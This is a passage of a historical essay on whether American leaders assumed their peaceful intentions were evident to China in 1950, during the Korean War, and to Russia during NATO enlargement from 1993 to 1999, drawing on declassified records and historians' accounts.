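Ovodenko finds three premises behind the prevailing view. One was that Moscow controlled Beijing. A National Security Council paper of August 1950 called the Chinese Communists a "Soviet satellite force in Asia". On that premise, Beijing's view of American intentions hardly mattered, and officials looked for signs of Chinese intentions in what the Soviet Union did. CIA's *Threat of Soviet Intervention in Korea* (1950), an assessment of 12 October, found that Moscow had given no indication that it meant to intervene directly. James Wilkinson, the consul general in Hong Kong, reasoned that the Soviets could hardly push their most important satellite into a devastating war unless they were ready to fight beside it.

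Another premise was that Beijing weighed costs and benefits as Washington did, which is mirror-imaging. CIA's *Critical Situations in the Far East*, also of 12 October, said that the Chinese Communists "undoubtedly fear the consequences of war with the US" and that the most favourable moment for intervention had passed. MacArthur's intelligence staff in Tokyo reached a similar conclusion from their studies of American air power. A North Korean division needed over 200 tons of supplies a day, and by early autumn bombing had cut some divisions to about a tenth of that. The staff expected the Chinese to suffer in the same way. Acheson's best-known remark from these months, that Chinese intervention would be "sheer madness", was also about what China stood to gain or lose. It does not show that he thought Beijing trusted the United States.

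Ovodenko argues that Truman and Acheson thought Beijing saw American statements and military actions much as they did. On his account, officials expected Chinese leaders to recognise American public statements as genuine, and Acheson and Henderson presumed that with continued reassurance Beijing would come to see American policy toward Taiwan as benign.

The evidence for this premise is weaker than for the other two. Officials repeatedly wrote that China was a satellite and that it would lose, but Ovodenko quotes no document in which Acheson or Truman says that Beijing believes the assurances. He infers it largely from the fact that they kept giving assurances and from what they left out. For instance, he notes that when Acheson rejected more aid for Chiang, he did not openly acknowledge that Beijing might take American assurances as cover for an attack. This is a fair observation, but Acheson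 could have had many reasons to leave that out of a memorandum on military supplies. Truman's "unfriendly act" remark is better evidence, because in it he tries to predict how Beijing would read a hostile move and gets it badly wrong.

Any one of the three premises could have led officials to expect China to stay out. An official who believed that Moscow made the decision, or that China would not risk a losing war, could have expected this even while knowing that Beijing was frightened. So the failure to foresee the attack does not show that any official assumed China could see America's peaceful intentions, and historians have offered several other explanations for that failure.

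Ovodenko is more persuasive in showing how much officials worried, which many earlier accounts missed. Over five reports between 2 July and 25 August, the National Security Council went from hardly discussing Chinese intervention to calling it a "strong" possibility. State Department planners considered restricting operations in the North for political reasons, including to avoid needless provocation. On 9 October the Joint Chiefs sent MacArthur new orders solely about what to do if the Chinese intervened. Even Rusk, who had dismissed Zhou's threat, wrote on 14 October that a Chinese declaration of war was improbable but not impossible.

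This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the assumption, in which the rival knows one's intentions without being told. Truman and Acheson repeatedly told Beijing what theirs were. They disciplined officers whose speeches might mislead Beijing about those intentions, and proposed an inquiry when American pilots bombed outside Korea by mistake. Some of their statements were no doubt also meant for allies and American voters. But if they had thought their intentions were already obvious, they would have had little reason to take so much trouble over Beijing's reaction.

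The weak form of the assumption, that a rival will believe one's intentions are peaceful once told, fits American leaders better, but not all of them. According to the Department of the Army's *Memorandum of Teletype Conference* (1950), MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo told Washington in July that there were "no known diplomatic steps which would deter" the Chinese government. Hooker plainly thought words would not be enough, and Jessup seems to have thought they had not worked so far. The best evidence that Acheson and Truman held the weak form is that they kept offering the same kind of assurances after Beijing had shown that it did not believe them.

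### Visible restraint in October and November

Officials had also considered forms of restraint that the Chinese could have seen, but most of these were dropped during the advance. The State Department proposed occupying North Korea mainly with South Korean and other Asian troops, who would hold only key points while the Americans left as early as possible. Korean War Online quotes MacArthur's reply that this seemed "entirely feasible and practicable". Later in October, however, he ordered his commanders to drive north with all their forces. He also lifted the restriction on non-Korean troops, arguing that it had applied only if the enemy surrendered. The Army's history says this conflicted with his instructions from the Joint Chiefs. Chinese officers watching the frontier would now see American troops approaching it instead of the Koreans originally planned.

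The Chinese attacked suddenly on 25 October, mauled several South Korean regiments and an American one, and just as suddenly broke off in early November. American leaders were unsure what this meant. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said on 31 October that Chinese actions were "halfway between" the possibilities he had planned for. According to Korean War Online, General J. Lawton Collins, the Army chief of staff, suggested the same day that China might be trying to save face. The CIA decided that China was mainly worried about its border and about the hydroelectric plants on the Yalu. Some Americans now thought that China's fears were limited and that they could calm them, but MacArthur, their commander in the field, rejected this view and told Marshall that China had become "aggressively imperialistic".

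John Davies, a colleague of Hooker's on the Policy Planning Staff, gave a fuller account of how Beijing might see things in *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea*, a draft of 7 November (Davies 1950). He wrote that "however mistaken it may be", the Chinese government regarded the UN forces as hostile. He traced its distrust to five years of civil war, in which the Communists had seen the United States as their enemy's ally, and to the frustration over Taiwan that summer. He thought people abroad took American talk of preventive war more seriously than Americans did. Nor did he think the UN flag reassured the Chinese, because they saw the organisation in Korea as an alliance of the free world. Davies thought China might be "on the rampage" and suspected that Moscow was encouraging it. He wanted the United States to mobilise, but warned that if it did so without any sign of moderate intent,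 its adversaries would see an aggressive design that they might have to forestall. He thought it was too late for isolated assurances, such as promises about the hydroelectric plants, to mollify anyone.

Britain, France, Canada and other allies went beyond assurances and suggested a demilitarised zone on the Korean side of the Manchurian border, to make it clear that the UN forces had no aggressive intentions against China. Acheson described the plan to a Senate inquiry in June 1951, as reported in the N.Z. Press Association's *Evidence By Mr Acheson*. MacArthur had rejected it in November 1950. Collins had a similar idea, that MacArthur might stop five miles short of the border.

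A buffer zone would have been a stronger message than any speech, because Chinese soldiers could have looked across the river and seen that nobody was there. It would presumably also have carried a military risk, since the enemy might have used the strip to regroup. MacArthur may have refused for that reason alone, without any view about whether Beijing needed reassuring. Acheson's account should also be read with caution, because he was testifying in an inquiry into Truman's dismissal of MacArthur. He had every reason to present the refusal as MacArthur's decision, although Truman, as MacArthur's superior, could have overruled him.

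### Truman's statements of 16 and 30 November

On 16 November, Truman read reporters a prepared statement about China (Truman Library 1950). He said that the United Nations would keep the Chinese frontier "inviolate", protect legitimate Chinese interests near it, and withdraw from Korea once the country was stable and unified. He added that the United States had never intended to carry the fighting into China. Truman presumably made these substantial promises because he thought some people needed to hear them, and to that extent the statement counts against the strong form.

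In the same statement, though, he treated the matter as already proven. He called China's "professed belief" that the UN forces meant to cross the border a "pretext" for attacking. Both terms suggest that the Chinese were only pretending to be afraid. He claimed that UN resolutions "and every other action taken by the United Nations" showed "beyond any doubt" that nobody had ever intended to cross it. If Chinese leaders or the Chinese people thought otherwise, he said, "it can only be because they are being deceived" by those who stood to gain from a wider war.

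Truman thus assumed that any Chinese who doubted America's peaceful intentions were either lying or had been deceived. He did not consider that they might have watched the same events and reached a different conclusion. Yet "every other action" included an advance to the Chinese border that had begun as the rescue of South Korea, and a bombing campaign that had strayed into China more than once. Truman knew that the raids on China were accidents and that the advance was supposed to stop at the Yalu, but his case was beyond doubt only to someone who already knew this.

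The talk of deception was probably more than propaganda, because Davies had suggested privately that Moscow might be inflaming Chinese suspicions. But Davies called those suspicions "already marked" and gave reasons for them that had nothing to do with Moscow. Truman didn't mention those reasons, and spoke instead of America's "long-standing friendship for the people of China". The Communists were unlikely to remember it that way, because they had just fought a civil war against an army that America supported.

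The statement did not mention a buffer zone. When a reporter asked Truman afterward whether he was ruling one out, he replied that the statement spoke for itself.

Eight days later American intelligence agencies concluded that there were still no definite signs of a major Chinese offensive. MacArthur had just begun what he hoped would be the last attack of the war. On the night of 26 November the Chinese attacked with thirty divisions, though American intelligence had counted only twelve. Over the next two months they drove the UN forces back some 200 miles.

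In another statement, which he read on 30 November, Truman said that China had attacked despite "prolonged and earnest efforts to bring home" to its leaders "the plain fact" that neither the United Nations nor the United States had aggressive intentions toward it (Truman Library 1950). This is almost a perfect example of the weak form. If the fact was plain, the Chinese should have accepted it once they had heard it explained, and Truman thought his government had explained it thoroughly. He did not consider that the Chinese might have found the explanation unconvincing.

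The statements also differ in who Truman thought had been deceived. On 16 November he thought the Chinese authorities might have been deceived as well as the people. By 30 November he thought the authorities had heard the truth and attacked anyway, and that the Chinese people had been "forced or deceived" into serving Russian ends. A was in much the same position with its neighbour B once it had ruled out fear as an explanation. Truman had stronger evidence, because a surprise attack by thirty divisions is much harder to explain away than a mobilisation. He announced that the United States would rapidly increase its military strength.

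Truman had plenty of reasons to insist in public, during a military disaster, that American aims were obvious, so these statements do not prove what he privately believed. The government described its aims the same way in some confidential correspondence. In a message of 28 November for the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, the State Department (1950) called the Chinese offensive "openly aggressive" and said that American purposes in Korea had not changed and still included keeping the fighting local. This supports the view that the government was sincere about its aims, but it does not show whether Truman thought the Chinese had believed him. The best evidence on that question is still his phrase about the "plain fact".

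Beijing could also follow the rest of the press conference on 30 November. A reporter asked whether UN aircraft would now bomb across the Manchurian border, and Truman said he could not answer that morning. Another asked about the atomic bomb. Truman said that there had "always been active consideration of its use", though he did not want to see it used, and that the commander in the field (MacArthur) would have charge of the weapons, as he always had. Later that day the White House issued a press release explaining that only the president could authorise the bomb and that he had not done so. The White House said it wanted to make certain that there was "no misinterpretation" of his answers.

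## Would China have fought anyway?

Even if Truman had convinced Mao that American troops would never cross the Yalu, China might have attacked them if it had other reasons to fight. Historians have argued about those reasons for decades, and their answers have shifted as Chinese and Soviet records have come out.

In *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960), Allen Whiting argued that China fought reluctantly, out of fear for its own security. He had no access to Chinese archives, so he worked from Western intelligence, Chinese newspapers and Beijing's radio broadcasts. On his account, China hoped for a political settlement in the summer of 1950, began serious military preparations only in September, and sent its army after Washington had ignored its warnings about the 38th parallel. Kim writes in *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* that Western scholars came to agree almost unanimously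 that China would have stayed out if UN troops had stopped at the parallel. If those scholars were right, American officials overlooked a fear they could have calmed by stopping there.

Chen (1994), in *China's Road to the Korean War*, writes that he believed this too until the late 1980s, when he was surprised by newly released Chinese papers. They showed that Mao was already inclined to send troops in early August, more than a month before the Inchon landing. Chen came to think there was "little possibility" of averting China's entry. In his view, Mao wanted not only to protect the border but also to restore China's standing in the world, promote revolution across Asia, and keep the Chinese revolution from losing momentum after its victory.

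Mao used the war for domestic ends. On 10 October, two days after he first ordered troops into Korea, the party called for a harsher campaign against "reactionaries". By May 1951 it had arrested more than 2.5 million people and executed 710,000. But that may not be why he entered the war, and Chen himself thinks Mao would have tried to transform Chinese society anyway.

### Preparations in July and August

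The records from that summer support Chen on timing. On 7 July China's military leaders decided to station four armies and three artillery divisions on the Korean border by 5 August. On 12 July Mao told a North Korean general that he had 320,000 men ready if North Korea wanted them. Kim reports that by late August Zhou was openly regretting that China had not used this force to push Syngman Rhee, South Korea's president, "off into the sea". On 5 July the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, had promised to try to provide air cover if China fought, but he did not want the Chinese in the war that early.

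The records also show considerable fear. On 4 August, Mao told the Politburo, the party's top committee, that if the Americans won, they would become conceited and threaten China. Gao Gang, who commanded in the northeast, warned his officers that the Americans would build up their strength in Korea and then attack Manchuria. Kim also describes a panic in Chinese cities, where people emptied their bank accounts and bought up rice and penicillin. Rumours spread that Chiang Kai-shek was coming back, and reports of them reached Mao every day.

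The early preparations count against Whiting's chronology more than against his explanation, because a frightened government can also prepare early and may prefer to fight while its ally is winning. But the preparations do rule out the idea that China became alarmed only when American troops approached its border.

### Mao's refusals in October

Inchon made intervention much more dangerous. On 2 October Mao drafted a telegram to Stalin promising troops, but most of his senior colleagues objected that afternoon. Chen believed Mao sent the telegram. Kim, using Russian records, finds that Mao held it back and gave the Soviet ambassador a different message that night. In it Mao said that China's troops were not strong enough and that war with the United States would ruin China's plans for peaceful reconstruction.

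Zhou gave Panikkar his warning, which threatened war, within hours of Mao's message telling Stalin that China would not fight. The American officials who suspected a bluff therefore had a better case than their critics usually admit.

On 5 October the Politburo changed course and agreed to send troops, counting on Soviet air cover. A UN committee had just approved the advance into North Korea, and Stalin was pressing Mao to act. On 11 October Zhou met Stalin and learned that the Soviet air force would not be ready to support Chinese troops for at least two months. They agreed that China should stay out. Mao accepted this on 12 October and ordered his armies to stop, but the next day the Politburo decided to fight anyway.

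Kim takes Mao's refusals at face value. Shen Zhihua, a Chinese historian who has worked extensively in Soviet archives, thinks Mao made his message of 2 October deliberately vague, to gain time to persuade his colleagues and to get better terms from Stalin. Chen suspects that Zhou's reluctance at the Black Sea was also a bargaining tactic. Both readings are possible, but Mao also told a North Korean envoy on 3 October that he would send no troops, and halting his own armies on 12 October was a big step to take for a bluff.

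Chinese publications may not settle the matter. Chen warned in 1994 that China was releasing documents selectively, and Kim notes that an official chronology of Mao's life, published in 2013, omits both messages in which he agreed on 12 October to stay out. Still, if Mao was prepared to stay out as late as 12 October, Chen's phrase "little possibility" is too strong.

### What changed Mao's mind

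Mao explained the final decision in a telegram to Zhou on 13 October, which Chen prints. He wrote that if the enemy reached the Yalu, reactionaries at home and abroad would grow bolder, China would have to keep its border army in the northeast, and the enemy would control southern Manchuria's electric power. All of these harms could happen without an American invasion, but others did fear one. Peng Dehuai, who was to command the Chinese forces, had told the Politburo on 5 October that Americans on the Yalu could find an excuse to attack at any time.

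Shen, as Kim summarises him, argues instead that Mao went ahead without air cover because he wanted Soviet security guarantees and economic help later on. Mao did gain Stalin's trust by fighting, though he may have valued that trust without it being his main reason. To the extent that Shen is right, Mao was trying to impress Stalin, and no American promise could have given him what he wanted.

Kim himself argues that Mao expected the UN forces to stop near a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan, across the narrow part of the peninsula. China could then occupy the mountains to the north without fighting and spend six months equipping its army. Kim suggests that American restraint encouraged this hope. MacArthur had drawn a line north of Pyongyang that only South Koreans were to cross, and North Korea had told China about it. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, had also assured India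 that only Korean troops would be near the Chinese frontier, and Panikkar relayed the message on 10 October. Kim concludes that measures meant to keep China out hastened its entry.

If he is right, Beijing did believe some of what it heard. It believed a statement about where troops would stop, which it could check against their movements, and used the information to plan its own advance. Believing that statement was very different from believing that the United States was harmless.

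Kim's evidence for this is partly circumstantial. He infers that Peng got the idea of a halt from a North Korean visitor on 12 October. Panikkar's message was addressed to Zhou, who was in the Soviet Union when it arrived. In the telegram Kim quotes, Mao expects the enemy to stop out of concern at China's arrival and does not mention any American promise.

Other orders fit badly with a plan to avoid fighting. In the telegram of 13 October, Mao hoped to destroy several South Korean divisions. Chen describes how Chinese soldiers later crossed the river only after dark, wearing North Korean uniforms, to surprise the enemy. They could not deter an enemy who did not know they were there. Chen's simpler explanation is that Mao limited his first objectives because he had no air cover.

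### Would a halt or a promise have worked?

Thomas Christensen, a political scientist, has used Mao's telegrams to challenge the usual account of the crisis, which rests on deterrence theory. *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 11* (Xia, Brazinsky and colleagues, 2012) discusses the broader argument of his later book, *Worse than a Monolith*. Christensen holds that a government trying to restrain an adversary needs to combine a credible threat with a credible assurance. He also distinguishes a state that sees an opportunity to gain from one that expects to become more vulnerable if it waits.

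In early October 1950, Stalin wrote to Mao that if war was unavoidable, it should come now, before Japan recovered its military strength and became an American ally. A promise not to cross the Yalu would not have answered this argument. An adequate assurance would have had to cover Japan and probably Taiwan too. Hooker proposed something close to this, but his colleagues did not consider it.

A halt at the 38th parallel would probably have kept China out of the war that autumn. Kim finds that after Inchon, Chinese leaders had reduced their aim to stopping the UN forces at the parallel, and that on 4 October most of those at an enlarged Central Committee meeting still opposed intervention. China's leaders could therefore have accepted a halt as success. A halt would not have ended the quarrel over Taiwan, so a later war would still have been possible.

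By mid-October, a halt between Pyongyang and Wonsan could have achieved less. Mao told Zhou on 14 October that if the enemy stayed there for six months, the Chinese would not attack during that time and would then discuss again whether to do so. Chinese troops would still have entered North Korea, and the two sides would have faced each other through the winter while the Chinese trained with Soviet weapons. That might have led to negotiations or to a Chinese offensive in the spring.

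Britain and others proposed a buffer zone later still, in November, when the Chinese were already in Korea in force. Chen explains that Peng had pulled his troops back some 30 kilometres to look weak and draw MacArthur into a trap. Some Americans had taken the lull as a sign that China's fears were limited. A halt would have kept the UN army out of the trap, which is a strong argument for it, but there is little reason to think it would have persuaded the Chinese to go home. By 21 December, after their victories, Mao was ordering Peng to cross the 38th parallel.

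Chen, who contributed to the roundtable on Christensen's book, compares Korea with Vietnam. In 1964 and 1965, Washington and Beijing both carefully signaled their limits, by actions as well as words, and they avoided a direct war. But the United States also kept its army out of North Vietnam, so the comparison supports halting an advance at least as much as it supports explaining one's intentions more clearly.

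### What China understood correctly

Chinese leaders had reason to object to what the United States was doing even if they understood it correctly. By October, American leaders were using force to try to unify Korea. Success would have destroyed a friendly communist government and put either American troops or an American ally on China's border. The Seventh Fleet was already keeping Mao from taking Taiwan.

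Jervis's test is to ask what would have happened if each side could have read the other's archives. Mao would have found that Washington had ordered its forces to stop at the Yalu and had no plan to invade Manchuria. That would have weakened Gao's and Peng's predictions of an attack, although neither man was talking only about 1950. But Mao would also have found the plan to abolish North Korea, and he would still have worried about the border army and the power supply. The conflict therefore combined a real clash of interests with an exaggerated fear of what the Americans would do next.

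This weakens Truman's complaint that China had ignored a "plain fact". He was answering the charge that the United States meant to invade China, without offering to give up the unification of Korea. A Chinese leader could therefore have believed what he said about the frontier and still gone to war.

### Other reasons for the American surprise

In the Wilson Center's *Chinese and American Misjudgment and the Making and Prolonging of the Korean War*, Chen blames American contempt for China. He points out that American intelligence had known about the Chinese troops along the Yalu since late summer, but policymakers thought China was too backward and weak to dare fight the United States. MacArthur's talk at Wake Island of a slaughter fits this description. Contempt explains the dismissal of Zhou's warning more directly than a belief that Beijing felt safe, because policymakers who despised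 China's army had little reason to ask whether China was frightened.

However, some of what looks like contempt was reasonable inference. Kim finds that American leaders assumed the best time for China to intervene was while UN forces were clinging to a small area around Pusan, in the far southeast. When China let that moment pass, American officials became more confident that it would stay out. They could not know that Mao had been eager to go in and that Stalin had not wanted him to.

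The Americans were right that their air power frightened the Chinese. On 17 October several of Peng's senior commanders asked to wait until spring because they had few anti-aircraft guns and no air support. But the Americans misjudged how much Mao would risk. Peng argued, and Mao agreed, that even a defeat in Korea would be no worse than if the Communists had won their civil war a few years later. Ellis (2026), in *The United States and the Causes of War*, treats China's entry as a failure of American deterrence. Deterrence did fail, but Chinese leaders understood the likely punishment fairly well, so louder threats probably would not have changed their minds.

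In *Catastrophe on the Yalu*, Riedel puts most of the blame on MacArthur, who kept the CIA out of his Tokyo headquarters. His intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, dismissed captured Chinese soldiers as a few advisers, and his headquarters put Chinese strength in Korea at less than a tenth of the true figure. This helps explain why the attack in late November was such a shock, but it explains much less about the decision to cross the parallel, which Truman and his advisers made in September. British intelligence, which did not depend on Willoughby, also thought Chinese intervention unlikely, even though Britain's military chiefs had been worried since July.

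Domestic politics may also have pushed Truman north after Inchon, since stopping at the moment of victory would have been hard to defend, but the evidence for this is thinner. In January 1951 Acheson feared "the fury of Congress and the press" if the United States supported a ceasefire, and he may well have had similar fears in October. But he gave British diplomats different reasons on 4 October, saying that forces were already in motion and that "a greater risk would be incurred by showing hesitation and timidity". He evidently knew that going forward was risky too.

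There was also a limit to what any intelligence service could have predicted. If Kim is right about Mao's refusals, China's final decision was only two days old when Truman met MacArthur on 15 October. An analyst who had read all of Mao's messages to Stalin up to 12 October would have concluded that China was staying out. Chen dates the main crossing of the Yalu to the evening of 19 October, later than Cohen's estimate.

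### How much the assumption explains

The assumption that peaceful intentions are evident best explains why the Americans trusted verbal assurances to work. Acheson and Truman kept offering them about the frontier while their army's actions made them hard to believe. The assumption also explains well why Truman was bewildered that China could see his government as a threat. It is a poor explanation for the surprise at the timing and strength of the Chinese attack, because Willoughby's estimates and Peng's concealment are enough to explain that.

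The assumption partly explains the advance. Leaders who understood how frightened Beijing was would have had more reason to keep American troops away from the border, or to take up Hooker's plan. But they might still have gone north, because they wanted a unified Korea. Acheson's remarks on 4 October suggest he would have accepted a good deal of risk to get it.

The assumption explains little about China's decision. Mao was preparing to fight in July, before the United States had decided to cross the parallel, and in October he was weighing Stalin's demands, his own hold on power and the loss of North Korea. American leaders could have made war with China less likely by stopping their advance, and they might have done so if they had seen it as Beijing did. Telling Mao more convincingly that they meant no harm would probably not have kept China out of the war.

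## Did NATO governments expect Russia to see enlargement as harmless?

Anyone in Washington who thought Moscow saw enlargement as harmless had much less excuse than Truman did in 1950, when American and Chinese leaders had no reliable way to talk to each other. The leaders who enlarged NATO after the Cold War met their Russian counterparts frequently, and the Russians told them many times, in person and in writing, that they objected.

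NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is the alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries formed in 1949 against the Soviet Union. Its members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. It had 16 members when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and 32 by 2024, including three former Soviet republics.

People arguing about enlargement often confuse three beliefs that Western leaders might have held. Leaders might have thought Russia already knew that NATO was harmless, which is the strong form of the assumption of evident intentions. They might have thought Russia would accept this after enough explanation, which is the weak form. Or they might have thought that Russia objected, would go on objecting, and would have to put up with enlargement. A leader who holds only the third belief may be reckless, but he is not making the mistake of assuming that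 his intentions are evident, because he knows how Russia sees his policy.

The best records are American and date from 1993 to 1997. They show officials who hoped to persuade Russia and, from about 1995, officials who increasingly expected it to give way. Hardly anyone seems to have thought Russia was already content.

### Partnership for Peace, 1993–94

The National Security Archive's *Russian president led to believe Partnership for Peace was alternative* (2018) collects many of these records. The Archive is a Washington research group that gets government papers declassified and publishes them.

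A State Department memorandum of early September 1993 comes closest to the strong form. Lynn Davis and Stephen Flanagan proposed a calendar for enlargement that ended with Russia, Ukraine and Belarus joining in 2005. They thought NATO could expand with "Russia's OK too", because Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had just acknowledged in Warsaw that countries could choose their own alliances. If Russia turned threatening, they wrote, NATO might stop after admitting Romania, Albania and the Baltic states, and even this "need not be seen as a threat to Moscow". But they also described NATO's challenge for the next generation as "containing and coopting Russian power", which would not have reassured a Russian reader.

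Yeltsin wrote to President Bill Clinton on 15 September that even moderate Russians would see enlargement as isolating their country. James Collins, the senior American diplomat in Moscow, warned in October that the subject was "neuralgic". He wrote that everyone in Moscow would see a plan to expand NATO without leaving membership open to Russia as "neo-containment", however carefully NATO worded it.

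Clinton's secretary of state, Warren Christopher, took a milder proposal to Yeltsin on 22 October. Under the Partnership for Peace, NATO would cooperate militarily with any willing country in the region, including Russia. Yeltsin asked whether this meant "a partnership and not a membership". Christopher said yes, and Yeltsin called it a stroke of genius. Christopher waited until then to add that NATO would consider membership as "a longer term eventuality". In his memoirs Christopher suggested that Yeltsin had misunderstood, but the Archive's editors think the American record supports the Russians' complaint that he misled them. Either way, Christopher would hardly have broken the news so gently if he had thought Russia saw enlargement as harmless.

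In January 1994, Clinton told the Czech president, Václav Havel, that NATO's members could not yet agree on guarantees for Eastern Europe, partly because "the reaction in Russia could be the reverse of what we want". He also said that Russia was no near-term threat, but that if "historical trends do reassert themselves", the Partnership for Peace would let NATO move quickly to deter it. The next day he announced that the question was no longer whether NATO would take new members, "but when and how".

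The Russians understood NATO's intentions better than their protests suggest. In 1993 their foreign intelligence service, under Yevgeny Primakov, published a report on enlargement. The report acknowledged that NATO did not intend to attack Russia. It still opposed enlargement, because the largest military grouping in the world would move close to Russia's borders, and Russia would have to revise its war plans and redeploy its forces when it was trying to cut spending. An American who assumed that Russia knew NATO planned no attack would have been right about that, but wrong to infer that Russia would therefore not object.

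Russian leaders similarly assumed that their neighbours would see Russia as harmless. Pavel Grachev, the defence minister, told his American counterpart that Eastern Europe and the Baltic states should not speculate about "the mythical Russian threat". But Lech Wałęsa, the president of Poland, considered the threat real, and told Clinton that Russia had signed many agreements with a pen in one hand and a grenade in the other.

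### The quarrel at Budapest

Throughout 1994 Clinton assured Yeltsin that enlargement would be slow and bring no surprises. On 1 December NATO announced a study of how to admit new members. After reading the announcement, Andrei Kozyrev, Russia's foreign minister, refused to sign the documents for the Partnership for Peace. Clinton wrote to Yeltsin that Kozyrev had misunderstood the announcement. Yeltsin replied that he disagreed, and on 5 December, at a summit in Budapest with Clinton present, he warned that Europe was in danger of "plunging into a cold peace".

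Nicholas Burns of Clinton's National Security Council staff wrote in a memorandum that Clinton was "really pissed off" (National Security Archive, 2021). But Clinton also said that the United States had to deal with Russia's "real and legitimate security concerns about NATO expansion". It was Yeltsin's public attack on him that surprised him. A leader who held the strong form would have wondered what Russia could be worried about, but Clinton does not seem to have done so.

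Vice-President Al Gore went to Moscow to repair the damage. According to the Russian record, he blamed a misunderstanding and "the inability on our part to clearly convey" what the Americans meant. This is the weak form of the assumption, which attributes Russia's unhappiness to a poor explanation. The Russians told Gore's delegation that their public saw NATO as either directed at Russia or kept going in case Russian democracy failed. Clinton had described the partnership to Havel in much the same way eleven months earlier, so on this point there was no misunderstanding.

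### How the Founding Act came about

In May 1995, Yeltsin told Clinton that he saw "nothing but humiliation for Russia" in enlargement. Clinton answered that he would not speed it up, but that if Yeltsin asked him to slow it down, "we'll just have to keep saying no".

Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, set out the American approach in an August 1996 planning paper (National Security Archive, 1996). He thought that Primakov, by then foreign minister, was looking for every possible way to delay or stop enlargement while also preparing for serious talks about Russia's relationship with NATO. Talbott wanted to convince him that Russia could gain something only through the talks and would "be left in the dust" if it stalled. He did not expect to win the Russians over, writing that they "cannot (and probably should not ever want to) endorse formally" the enlargement of NATO.

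Talbott did want to reassure Russia, and his paper shows that NATO could do some of this without giving up much. The Russians were worried about nuclear weapons moving closer to their border. NATO could truthfully say it had no need to put any in the new member states, because its aircraft could already reach their targets and would be more vulnerable further forward. But a NATO planning to attack Russia could have made the same promise for the same reason. Talbott was much less willing to give up things an attacker would want. Headquarters, storage sites, better airfields and regular exercises in the new member states could not be "on the table", and NATO had to stay free to respond if the threat changed.

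Clinton and Yeltsin met in Helsinki on 21 March 1997. The White House's *Morning Meeting with Russian President Yeltsin* (1997) records that Yeltsin called enlargement a mistake. He said he would sign an agreement with NATO only as "a forced step", because he saw no other solution. He wanted Clinton to rule out membership for the former Soviet republics, "especially Ukraine". He first demanded this in writing, then asked for an unpublished "gentlemen's agreement", then for a private word that they would not join soon, and finally for an assurance that they would not join in the first waves.

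Clinton refused every version. He said a secret promise would leak, frighten the Baltic states, and signal to the world that NATO was "still organized against Russia" but had agreed to stop at a certain line. He added that Finland's president had told him the night before that Finland could comfortably stay out of NATO as long as nobody said it could not join.

These are good arguments, but they did not address Yeltsin's concern. He complained that American naval exercises near Crimea were like Russians training people in Cuba, and asked, "How would you feel?" Clinton answered by listing what he had done to reassure Russia, including the promise about nuclear weapons and a proposal to freeze some levels of military equipment in Europe, without addressing the comparison. He said all of it was "designed to change the impression of NATO as something directed against Russia". Clinton thus still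 hoped to persuade Russians in general, though he knew he was not persuading Yeltsin, whom he told, "I know what a terrible problem this is for you."

Clinton could not give way partly because of Congress. He told Yeltsin that Congress would find out about any private promise and pass a resolution invalidating the agreement. Even appointing people who favoured Russia could be difficult. In *Could It Have Been Otherwise* (The American Interest, 2015), a former adviser to Secretary of State Madeleine Albright recalls that he had seen a new relationship with Russia as the big prize of the Cold War's end. When Clinton nominated him, a long list of organisations urged the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to vote no.

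NATO and Russia signed the Founding Act in Paris in May 1997. It created a council for consultation and declared that the two sides did not regard each other as adversaries. According to a March draft in the National Security Archive's *NATO Russia Charter* (1997), the act was meant to "strengthen mutual trust and cooperation". Gore had claimed earlier that Yeltsin was ready to "acquiesce" in enlargement, and American memoirs later claimed that he had. The National Security Archive (2024) disputes this, since Yeltsin never stopped calling enlargement a mistake. *The Importance of the Russia-NATO Founding Act in Russian-American Bilateral Relations*, a Russian account by Markaryan, argues that the act gave NATO formal permission to expand and only postponed the confrontation. Yeltsin could not stop enlargement, so he accepted the terms he could get. American officials had expected him to do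 so, but they described the result as trust.

### Kydd's trade-off

Andrew Kydd, whose arms-race model showed that states can fall into a spiral without making any error, applied similar reasoning to NATO. *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (Kydd, 2001) starts with the conditions that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had to meet before joining, including democracy, civilian control of the army, and the settlement of disputes with neighbours. A government that wanted to cooperate would accept these conditions, but one that wanted to keep a border quarrel alive would not. Meeting them was therefore a costly signal that NATO could use to pick out trustworthy members. The conditions also gave governments that wanted to join a reason to behave well.

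Enlargement put some of Russia's trust in NATO at risk, because the larger and more united the alliance became, the more an outsider had to fear if it turned out to be hostile. Kydd calls this a dilemma because enlarging could also build trust in Eastern Europe. If NATO had held back to keep Russia calm, the countries in between would have had less protection and less reason to settle their disputes.

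The size of the loss depends on how likely a peaceful NATO would be to enlarge. Suppose, with invented numbers as in the earlier example of A and B, that Russia thinks there is a 20% chance that NATO is hostile, and that a hostile NATO would certainly enlarge. If a peaceful NATO would certainly enlarge too, for Poland's sake, then Russia learns nothing when NATO enlarges, and its estimate stays at 20%. If a peaceful NATO would enlarge only half the time, the estimate rises to 33%, and if only one time in ten, to 71%.

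So enlargement does the most damage when Russia thinks a peaceful NATO would have held back. Yeltsin's protests may have added to the damage, though that goes beyond Kydd's argument. A peaceful alliance might enlarge without knowing that it was frightening Russia. But once Yeltsin had told Clinton in person that enlargement meant humiliation, a peaceful alliance had more reason to stop, and Russians could take NATO's failure to do so as a stronger sign of hostility. On the other hand, a Russian who understood how badly the Poles wanted to join would have expected even a friendly NATO to admit them.

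This account does not require anyone to have held a false belief. Clinton could have known exactly how much enlargement would harm his relations with Moscow and judged that Central Europe mattered more. Whether he was right depends on what would have happened without enlargement. Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson (2020), in *Evaluating NATO Enlargement*, stress that every assessment of the policy depends on such a counterfactual, though people who debate it usually consider only one issue, such as relations with Russia.

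### The enlargements of 1999 and 2004

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO on 12 March 1999. Twelve days later the alliance began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its repression in Kosovo, without authority from the UN Security Council and over Russia's objections. NATO called itself a defensive alliance, but Yugoslavia had not attacked any of its members. Clinton had told Yeltsin in Helsinki that Russia would be "a key part of the solution" if another Bosnia arose.

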